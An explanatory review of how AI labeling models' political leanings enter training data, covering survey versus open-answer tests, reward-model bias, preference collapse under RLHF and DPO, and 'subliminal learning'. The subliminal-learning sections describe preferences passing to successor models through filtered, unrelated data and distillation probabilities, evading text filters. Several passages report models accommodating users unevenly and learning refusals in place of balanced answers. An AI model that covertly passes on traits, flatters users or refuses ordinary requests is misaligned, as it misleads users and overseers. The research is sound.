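Timoneda's audit checks the companies' stated aim of neutrality without repeating their tests. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 treated the two political sides alike. The evidence is stronger against GPT-5.5, which took a position in 93% of its replies, than against Claude, where the asymmetry rests on 48 replies to strongly conservative users. The same two models also judged the replies, which could have biased the results, but the main results held with either judge's scores alone. A human coder checked 700 of the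 classifications and came within one point of the judges 78% of the time.

### Multiple choice against open writing

One objection to surveys is that hardly anyone gives a chatbot a list of answers to choose from when asking for information, an essay or an opinion. Forced answers can also be unstable. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, and told them to answer yes, neutral or no without explaining. Every model landed left of centre, and the bigger ones landed further left. But Simplescaling S1, a reasoning model, answered "neutral" to 21 statements in German and none in English, so it is hard to say which set of answers reflects its politics.

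Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free text, using 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Models judged each post in five multiple-choice formats, wrote a reply to it, and wrote a comment to post with a quotation of it. Another model then classified the free text as supporting, opposing, neutral or unsure. For one tuned model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, the team discarded the 27% of cases in which the multiple-choice answers were too inconsistent. In the remaining 1,460 cases, the multiple-choice answers, reply and comment all took the same position only 49% of the time. Annotators who examined 30 of the disagreements found few classification errors and many replies that agreed or disagreed only weakly.

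Even with open questions, the wording of the prompts can add a slant. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested this with two sets of 2,700 prompts on six disputed topics. One set used templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", filled in with a phrase for each topic and user stance. IssueBench, a benchmark of writing requests modelled on real chat logs, uses the same approach. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set in full, using real prompts as examples. Human annotators found this second set about as realistic as real prompts and the templates clearly less realistic.

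Three judge models from other developers rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. When supposedly neutral users asked for information on climate change, the templated prompts put the model 1.63 points toward urgent action and the realistic ones only 0.39. The phrase in the template was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently treated as implying that the problem is severe. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the answers were 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with realistic prompts. Most of the apparent lean had come from the questions. (Claude's idea of a neutral prompt may have a tilt too, and the study covered just two models.)

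Among the task types, requests for essays and other texts produced the most one-sided output, because the model mostly wrote what the user had asked for. Chalkidis argues that such requests measure the model's compliance more than its own stance.

Forced options may also explain why *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models almost always took a side on 24 sensitive issues. Many of its questions asked the model to choose, for example between Russia and Ukraine. Chalkidis used realistic neutral prompts and found GPT 5.4 mini within 0.3 points of neutral on that war. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if forced options push models to take sides.

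Alali and colleagues used a forced format, but they also tested how firm each stance was by rephrasing the questions, adding arguments for one or both sides, and translating the prompts. The stance held in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation shifted stances most, usually toward the side that speaks the prompt's language. DeepSeek backed the Chinese government on all five China questions, including Xinjiang and Tibet, while the other models mostly took the opposite view.

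*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compares models with real public commenters instead of using questionnaires. American agencies must publish proposed rules and invite the public to comment, and the team had models write feedback on 558 such proposals. They then matched the models' claims to those of real commenters and, where both addressed the same point, counted how often they took the same side. GPT-5 mini sided with government commenters 65% of the time and with labor unions 48%. The larger GPT-5 had a narrower gap, siding with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Four of the five models agreed least with unions, and asking the models to adopt a persona did not fix the skew.

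Models that a questionnaire places on the left may still not side with unions, apparently because of what they write about. Three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The models also expressed outright opposition in only 5.1% of their claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. GPT-5 mini mostly raised procedural points, and 4.5% of its claims appealed to values, compared with 26.6% of the human ones. No survey would pick up these differences, because respondents only choose among the positions it supplies.

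### What survives a change of method

The direction of the models' political lean is more consistent across tests than its size. OpenAI's early tuned models and the open models tested in Germany leaned left on questionnaires, and most of the models that Osman and colleagues tested supported posts by Democrats more than posts by Republicans. GPT 5.4 mini leaned toward climate action under both kinds of prompt, but when neutral users asked for information, it leaned about four times as far with templates as with the other kind.

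A single label such as "left-wing" describes the models less well. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's more liberal models gave conservative answers on religion. Barmettler (2026), whom Timoneda cites, found that most models lean left on questionnaires but vote like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok's restrictive answers on abortion are another exception, at least for now.

In both studies that tested this with open questions, OpenAI's models also accommodated users unevenly. GPT-5.5 agreed with liberal users on abortion but took a middle position with conservative ones. GPT 5.4 mini was similarly uneven on immigration. When users who wanted more immigration asked for information, its answers leaned toward more immigration by 1.62 points with templates and 0.78 with realistic prompts. When users wanted less, its answers leaned toward restriction by 0.42 points with templates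 and not at all with realistic prompts.

Models avoid taking positions in most open-ended formats, but forced-choice questions hide this. The tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested declined as few as 1–2% of survey questions, while most of the systems in Timoneda's study avoided taking a position on abortion at least three-quarters of the time. Osman and colleagues found that even in multiple choice, tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% for Gemma and from 0% to 11% for Llama.

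The multiple-choice format, though unrealistic, may be the relevant one for labelers. When a model writes example answers, it is doing open writing, where most current models give balanced answers or hold back. But when it must mark answer A or answer B as better, it has to choose, as on a multiple-choice test. The same model could therefore contribute fairly balanced answers to a training set while its rankings favoured one side of the immigration question.

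## How a labeling model's opinions enter the data it produces

A labeling model's opinions are easier to spot in text it writes than in ratings it gives. Anyone who opens the dataset can read a one-sided essay on immigration and object to it. But a reward model outputs only one number per answer, and a labeler that ranks answers records only one choice per pair, so a bias toward higher immigration shows up only when someone compares thousands of scores or choices. Even that comparison can miss a preference, because a labeler can pass one on through data that never mentions it.

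### What reward models score highly

In one respect, a reward model is easier to poll than a chatbot, because it cannot decline to answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from OpinionQA, the Pew survey collection that Santurkar and colleagues built, and gave each question to seven open reward models once per answer option. Each option ω of a question q then had a score r, which Elle turned into a share of opinion:

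$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

In the invented immigration poll, scores of 1.0 for "more", 0.6 for "fewer" and 0 for "no change" would become shares of 49%, 33% and 18%. Elle compared shares calculated this way with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues.

How closely the shares matched people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. The models agreed much more on which groups they matched better or worse. Across the seven models, the average rank correlation between their orderings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but close to zero for citizenship. The reward models matched Southerners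 and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people at the political extremes worse. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the instruction.

These groups are almost the opposite of those that OpenAI's early tuned models resembled. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) also tested reward models, using 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. All three of the open reward models in the test scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider for larger models, although the models also differed in their training data.

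Both studies included UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant, so part of the difference must come from the method. A reward model whose scores hardly vary between options produces a nearly even mix of answers, which will resemble the answers of any evenly divided group, whatever its politics. Elle's measure can therefore show a good match with a group even if the model doesn't favor that group's views. Comparing paired statements is closer to what a reward model does in training, where it compares two answers to one prompt.

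Fulay and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of people's tastes by training new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets (facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to draw false answers, and simple facts written by models) and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

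Nobody has fully explained this result. The team checked whether false and right-leaning statements shared similar phrasing, and found support for that only in the facts written by models. The tilt also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored best on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored better on taxes. On immigration, the team's published coefficients add up to a left lean in both the ordinary and the truth-trained reward models. All these reward models are now old, and neither study trained an assistant on the scores.

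A reward model probably gets some of these leanings from the language model it is built on. Developers usually take an existing language model and train it to output a score, so the reward model starts with whatever associations the earlier model had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

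In the team's earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one gave them to variants of "Freedom", although one developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The base models already differed in this way before any preference training.

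Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. During training on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third, then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs.

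The experiment held the labels fixed and still got different scores. So even if a perfectly representative panel of people labelled every pair, some of what the reward model favoured would come from the text used to train an earlier model. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is very different from a view on immigration.

### Turning a split vote into a single label

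A labeler can distort the data even if it leans no further than the public does. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts about immigration, each with one answer that argues for higher admissions and an equally good one that argues for lower, and 60% of people would pick the pro-admission answer. If a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 60 labels will favor higher admissions and 40 will favor lower.

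Now a model marks the same pairs, each time giving the pro-admission answer a probability of 60%. If the developer records the more probable choice, all 100 marks favor higher admissions. The entropy of the marks falls from 0.97 bits to 0, although the model's lean is no stronger than the public's.

The formula that links reward scores to comparisons shows how much information this destroys. A 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of

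$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

With a 100–0 split, the ratio has a zero underneath, so no finite gap fits the marks exactly. A gap of 3 gives 95%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and further training on the same marks keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it. (What an assistant does when it learns from such scores is the subject of the next section.)

Human pipelines can lose the split in opinion too. If three random people judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority verdict, a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35 in the labels. With 101 people per pair, it becomes about 98–2. A perfectly consistent labeling model has the same effect as a majority vote of a huge panel if it leans toward the majority's view. If it leans even slightly toward the minority's view, it turns 60–40 into 0–100.

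The developer could avoid this by sampling each mark according to the labeler's probabilities, which would restore the 60–40 mix in the example. But the probabilities may already be lopsided, as they were when Russo and colleagues sampled models' verdicts on divisive moral dilemmas. Giving the models random ages and genders, in the same proportions as the human commenters, brought them no closer to the human split than the plain GPT models.

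Averages can hide this loss. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), researchers compared ten models with 47 people on a standard questionnaire about values and on decisions in everyday scenarios. The average model and the average person ranked values almost alike, with correlations of 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the scenarios. But the models were strikingly uniform, while people varied a good deal. The same study gives a reason to examine a labeler's marks directly instead of polling it, since a model's questionnaire answers correlated only 0.32 with its own choices in the scenarios. (People did little better, at 0.41.)

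There is evidence on the other side, and it is fairly good. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions that three human annotators had also answered, and "hard to say" was one of the options. Every model chose it more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often again when all three had given different answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 13 models and a range of text-labeling tasks. The models matched a human coder less often on texts that divided the other coders, and they also disagreed more with one another there. (Whether mixing labelers from different developers puts this disagreement to use is a question for a later section.)

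Models' outputs often reflect that a question is contested, and the label format determines whether the dataset keeps that information. A forced choice between A and B loses it. Allowing ties keeps it, unless the developer then discards tied pairs as uninformative, which would tend to remove contested questions from the training set altogether. Recording the labeler's probability for each answer keeps the most information, but that probability may be a poor estimate of how people would split. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work across several tasks in which models generally struggled to predict human disagreement.

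### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

On moral questions where people mostly agree, recent models seem to judge much as people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judgments of 500 short moral cases, with three human annotators per case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases. Agreement was 88% among the annotators and 91% among the three models.

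For the cases about everyday wrongdoing, duties and fairness, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When judging everyday wrongdoing, they could pick several principles, such as harm, truthfulness or keeping promises. The team measured overlap as the number of principles that two judges both picked, divided by the number that either picked. The average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

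In one case, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. In a milder case, someone declined to walk the dog because they had walked it the day before. All three annotators found the excuse irrelevant, but several models marked it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%). Models also appealed much less often to promise-keeping, the principle that people cited most in these cases.

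Preference labels record only the verdict, so these differences would not appear in a dataset of rankings. They would appear in a labeler's critiques, revisions or example answers, because that text includes reasons. A later model could then learn the majority's verdicts along with a more moralising account of why they are right. The size of the gap is uncertain because the five annotators shared a broadly Central European background and the team selected the cases. Using the majority as the reference also removes the split votes, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how a model would handle a 60–40 question.

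### What a written principle leaves to the labeler

Developers write principles partly to keep a labeler's own leanings out of its decisions. This works when the principles clearly favour one answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where they don't. In its example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator might prefer one reply for its accuracy, another for sending the user to an expert, or a third for reducing the user's anxiety. All three principles are reasonable, so whoever ranks the replies also decides which principle matters most.

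Buyl and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion*. A labeler has it when two principles favour different answers, or when no principle clearly favours either. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which builds on their results, such pairs are more common in alignment data than one might assume. In the same results, annotators disagreed even on pairs where every relevant principle favoured the same answer. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found that the models' use of discretion differed significantly from human annotators' preferences.

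Constitutional AI is particularly open to this because the labeler does not weigh all the principles together. Anthropic has explained that the model uses one principle from the list each time it compares two answers. For the immigration pair, that might be a principle about privacy or insulting language. If both answers are civil and reveal nothing private, the principle gives no reason to prefer either, but the labeler still has to mark one as better. A labeler that slightly favors admitting more immigrants could choose the answer closer to that view on every such pair without breaking a rule.

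Vague instructions also leave room for the labeling model's opinions, as the instruction to pick the "least dangerous or hateful" response did in the earlier immigration example. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that telling a model to be "just" has the same problem, because any reading of the word will be culture-bound and likely to vary by language and era. It proposes supplementing the principles with decisions on actual cases by people of diverse backgrounds.

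A more detailed rubric has a limited effect on disagreement between judges, because they can agree about the attributes of two answers and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. In one case about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better, but all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent view on insight found the other answer more insightful.

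The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights from each judge's choices. Estimates from separate halves of the data were nearly the same for a given judge (reliability of at least 0.91), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. A rubric lists the attributes but usually leaves the weighting to the judge.

The stability of the weights is worrying because a labeler that resolves unclear cases the same way each time adds a consistent tilt to the data. If it resolved them at random, its choices on thousands of immigration pairs would roughly cancel out. The study suggests that judges would also be consistent in weighing housing costs against labour shortages, but it doesn't show which they would favour, because most of the attributes it tested had nothing to do with politics.

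### Preferences in data that never mentions them

Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that removing every political example from a labeler's output may not be enough to keep its opinions from reaching a model trained on the rest. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for a particular animal, had it write data unrelated to animals, such as sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A second model trained on what remained came to favour the same animal.

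Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument that depends on both models starting from the same parameters. A simplified version covers one small training step with a squared-error loss. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the labeler its preference. This change also shifts the labeler's outputs on unrelated prompts, including requests for numbers, by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. When the successor trains to reproduce those outputs, its parameters move by

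$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this move and the labeler's original change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so learning the numbers tends to pull the successor toward the labeler as a whole, including the part of the change that produced the preference. If the successor starts from different parameters, its J is different and the overlap can be negative. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, so a shared starting point seemed to be necessary.

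Tang and colleagues found that it isn't. They worked mostly with Pythia and OLMo base models, in pairs that differed in initial parameters, in the order or content of their pretraining text, in size or in architecture. In each pair, one model learned to favour an animal and wrote number sequences, and the other, its successor, trained on them. Control models trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers counted how many successors gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and measured by how much these successors exceeded their own matched controls.

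| Labeler and successor | Successors above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

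The effect in every row is far larger than chance would produce, but it is much weaker between unrelated models. Among the Pythia models, the strongest transfers between different models often came after training long enough to harm the successor's general language ability. Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When the team replaced the labeler's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia successors still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo.

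The effect was more consistent in *on-policy distillation*, a method that developers increasingly use. The successor writes the text, and the labeler supplies its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The successor then adjusts its own probabilities to match. A preference for bears passed from labeler to successor in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen models from different releases. Much of the preference seems to have passed through the probabilities of animal names, even though the filtered text contained no such names. In a related test, removing those names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

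It is less clear whether political opinions transfer this way. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals and, more briefly, for trees and colours. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) added actors and politicians. It confirmed the basic effect, but the strength varied with the trait, the task and the model, and one Ministral model did not show the effect. A preference for a politician is also simpler to learn than a lean on immigration that appears in only some arguments.

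### What a political filter can remove

Filtering out political content still removes the most direct route, because a successor can't copy essays it never sees. But a filter that reads the text can only catch opinions expressed there. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), a model with a preference for an animal paraphrased ordinary passages, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Successors trained on them still picked up the preference. For dolphins, it rose by 19.1 percentage points when the passages were unrelated to the animal and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. By analogy, a labeling model that favours higher admissions might pass on some of that lean even when it faithfully rewords an article opposing them.

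This experiment used the same model as labeler and successor, which is the riskiest case. The supervised phase of Constitutional AI is similar because the developer fine-tunes the original model on revisions it wrote itself. When a model from another company writes the data, as Qwen and DeepSeek models did for Olmo 3, hidden transfer should be much weaker, and screening the text for political values probably catches most of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to produce training data, but outsiders can't tell how closely those models' parameters are related to the successor's.

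In all of these experiments, the researchers also deliberately gave the original model a strong preference. Among the Pythia models that wrote numbers, those with stronger preferences passed them on more strongly, so a mild slant might transfer almost not at all. Nobody has measured this for a contested question.

Removing political text can fail to remove a political lean even without a hidden signal from a labeler. Fulay and colleagues took the political examples out of their truthfulness data, and the reward models still leaned left, possibly because they had already learned to associate truthfulness with left-leaning views in pretraining.

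The paraphrase study suggests checks that do not require reading the data, such as recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for the unwanted trait. Tracing a preference back to the training examples that caused it looks less promising, and *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this does not work reliably. Testing the labeler also has limits. In Tang and colleagues' distillation experiments, labelers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on where the preference had appeared in their own training documents.

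## How one round of training turns a mild preference into a single stance

A labeler that marks the answer favoring higher admissions as better in 60 of 100 pairs has a mild preference. A successor trained on those labels can argue for higher admissions in 60% of its answers or in 98%, depending on one setting in the training procedure. In experiments with ordinary preference data, however, stances have shifted less than these figures allow, and much of the shift comes before preference training, when the successor learns from example answers.

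### From a 60–40 split to 98–2

In the reinforcement stage, the assistant earns the reward model's score for each answer and pays a penalty for straying from the reference model. A number called β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the immigration prompt has only two possible answers, A for higher admissions and B for lower. Let p₀ be the share of A answers from the reference model and p the share after training. Training looks for the p that maximises

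$$p\,r(A) + (1-p)\,r(B) - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The part before the minus sign is the average score. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained mix has moved from the reference mix and equals zero when they match. At the best p, a tiny increase in A answers gains exactly as much score as it costs in penalty:

$$r(A)-r(B) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

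Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The trained model's odds of giving answer A are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward gap and shrinks as β rises. The same formula describes the end point of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model.

A reward model that fits a 60–40 split exactly has a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time, so its odds are 1. If β is 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the successor gives answer A 60% of the time, just as the labels did. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the successor gives answer A 98% of the time. The entropy of its answers falls from 1 bit to about 0.12. With no penalty, it would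 always give answer A, even if the labels had split 51–49.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this near-total loss of the minority answer *preference collapse* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The minority answer disappears because it scores slightly lower and a weak penalty does little to preserve it. The reward model in this example reproduces the labels perfectly, so the collapse does not come from a poor reward model, which researchers often blame for lopsided models.

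Amplification depends on the reward gap divided by β, and the gap depends on how the reward model scales its scores, so a published β is not enough to predict it. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to overfit their training data, in which case a different β may only correct the exaggerated scores. If a consistent labeler marks A as better in every pair, the gap grows so wide that the successor almost always answers A, even when β is 1.

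### Where the assistant starts

The result also depends on the reference model's own mix of answers. The table shows the formula's results for labels that split 60–40 in favour of A.

| Share of A answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

Only one of the twelve results matches the labels. When β is 1, the model mostly keeps its starting stance. For example, a model that began at 20% ends at 27%, even though the labels favour A. When β is 0.1, the side the labels favour becomes dominant from almost any starting point.

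Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the bias to lopsided reference models. If the reference model never gives a particular answer, no score can make the trained model give it, because the score only scales the answer's original probability, which is zero. They also showed that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with related measures of distance doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but training still moves the model toward the wrong target.

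If a labeler wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and nearly all the answers argued for higher admissions, preference training would start near the lopsided end of the table. Balanced labels would then do little to restore the missing view.

The evidence that such lopsidedness is common is weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open Meta models, and found that the reference model usually put nearly all of the probability on one answer of the pair. The reward models' preferences were much less extreme. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts are far less probable. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, an answer that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable, even if it makes the same argument. Xiao and colleagues suspect that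 length is part of the cause.

Finding a model's stance on immigration would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that argue for each side. Those totals could be nearly equal even if, in every pair of opposing answers, one is much more likely than the other. The formula applies to positions as well as single texts, provided that all the answers for a position earn the same score. If the scores vary, a weak penalty also favours whichever side has the best-scoring essay, so a small advantage in polish could look like a political lean.

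### A penalty that keeps the split

Xiao and colleagues worked out what would have to replace the usual penalty for the trained model to match the reward model's split. Up to terms that make no difference, the answer is to add the negative logarithm of each answer's own probability to its score. With two answers, training then maximises

$$p\,[r(A)-\ln p] + (1-p)\,[r(B)-\ln(1-p)]$$

An answer earns a bonus for being rare, and the bonus shrinks as the answer becomes more common. The best p satisfies

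$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{r(A)-r(B)}$$

With the gap of 0.41, the odds are 1.5 and the successor gives answer A 60% of the time, regardless of how the reference model answered. Averaged over answers, the bonus is the entropy of the model's output (in natural units), so the method rewards variety by exactly the amount needed to match the preferences. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference matching*.

Used directly, the bonus for rarity produced bad text. Nearly all possible strings are nonsense, and a reward model has never learned to score most of them, so the bonus encourages gibberish. One answer from a model trained this way repeated the word "thank" over and over. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is (lower is usually better), was above 2,300, compared with about 7 for the standard method.

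To address this, the team applied the bonus only to answers to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of answers, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%).

Despite those gains, perplexity in the Llama comparison rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and average answer length more than doubled. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so a method designed to keep the reward model's split still left the output less varied overall. The team trained on general helpfulness and harmlessness data and didn't test contested questions specifically.

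Preference matching can only preserve the split in the reward scores, so it can't restore a 60–40 split that is already missing from the labels.

### Which stage moves stances in practice

The formula assumes that training finds the best possible mix, but real training runs stop well before that. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked what happens during training by saving copies of small Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models at intervals through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training.

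At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", five times each. The questions covered 11 topics and came from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them. The method averages stances by topic, so it would not distinguish a model that wavers on every question from one that takes firm but opposing stances on different questions.

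Supervised fine-tuning had a large, rapid effect, and its direction depended on the data. The team used two datasets with model-written answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that gave near-unanimous survey answers in the tests by Santurkar and colleagues. Of the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca supported the topic.

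The trained models showed the same pattern. WildChat and Alpaca weren't built to teach opinions about immigration, but training on them changed the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on the subject. WildChat raised the neutral share by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points.

The team examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A successor could therefore learn to be neutral on immigration mostly by learning not to discuss it, which would reduce its perspective coverage even though its default stance looked moderate.

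Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. SimPO is similar to DPO but has no reference model, and it mostly stops training on a pair of answers once the better one scores higher by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this preference training caused "minimal to no value drift".

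"Minimal" seems to understate some of the paper's own figures. After training on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, and support for immigration rose by 18 and 11 points respectively. DPO barely changed support on either topic but raised opposition by 10 points on both. The neutral share fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of method and topic tabulated for this dataset. These changes are smaller than the 38-point jump from WildChat, and the figures for abortion are modest, so the claim that fine-tuning matters more still looks right. But a 27-point shift in one round would be serious if later rounds repeated it.

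### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. They call the difference in position the *value gap*, and measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_s \left(p_{\text{chosen}}(s) - p_{\text{rejected}}(s)\right)^2}$$

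Here s runs over support, neutral and oppose. Suppose one immigration answer is 70% likely to be supportive, 20% neutral and 10% opposed, and the other is 60%, 30% and 10%. The gap is 0.14. The gap between a plainly supportive answer and a plainly opposed one is 1.41, the maximum. A labeler that leans toward higher admissions can favour that side only when the two answers differ on the issue, so it has few chances to do so in a dataset where most gaps are small.

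To test the effect of large gaps, the team made a dataset of 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always the chosen one in one version of the data and always the rejected one in another. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that took the chosen side, for the Llama model first fine-tuned on WildChat.

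| Topic and chosen side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Before DPO, the model was neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time. Afterwards, it took whichever side the labels favoured in the large majority of its answers. This is the closest these experiments come to the single stance that the formula predicts, although the labels were one-sided from the start, not split 60–40.

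Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and only partly installs opposing ones. The immigration results loosely fit this account, but the abortion results don't, because DPO moved the model slightly further toward opposition than toward support.

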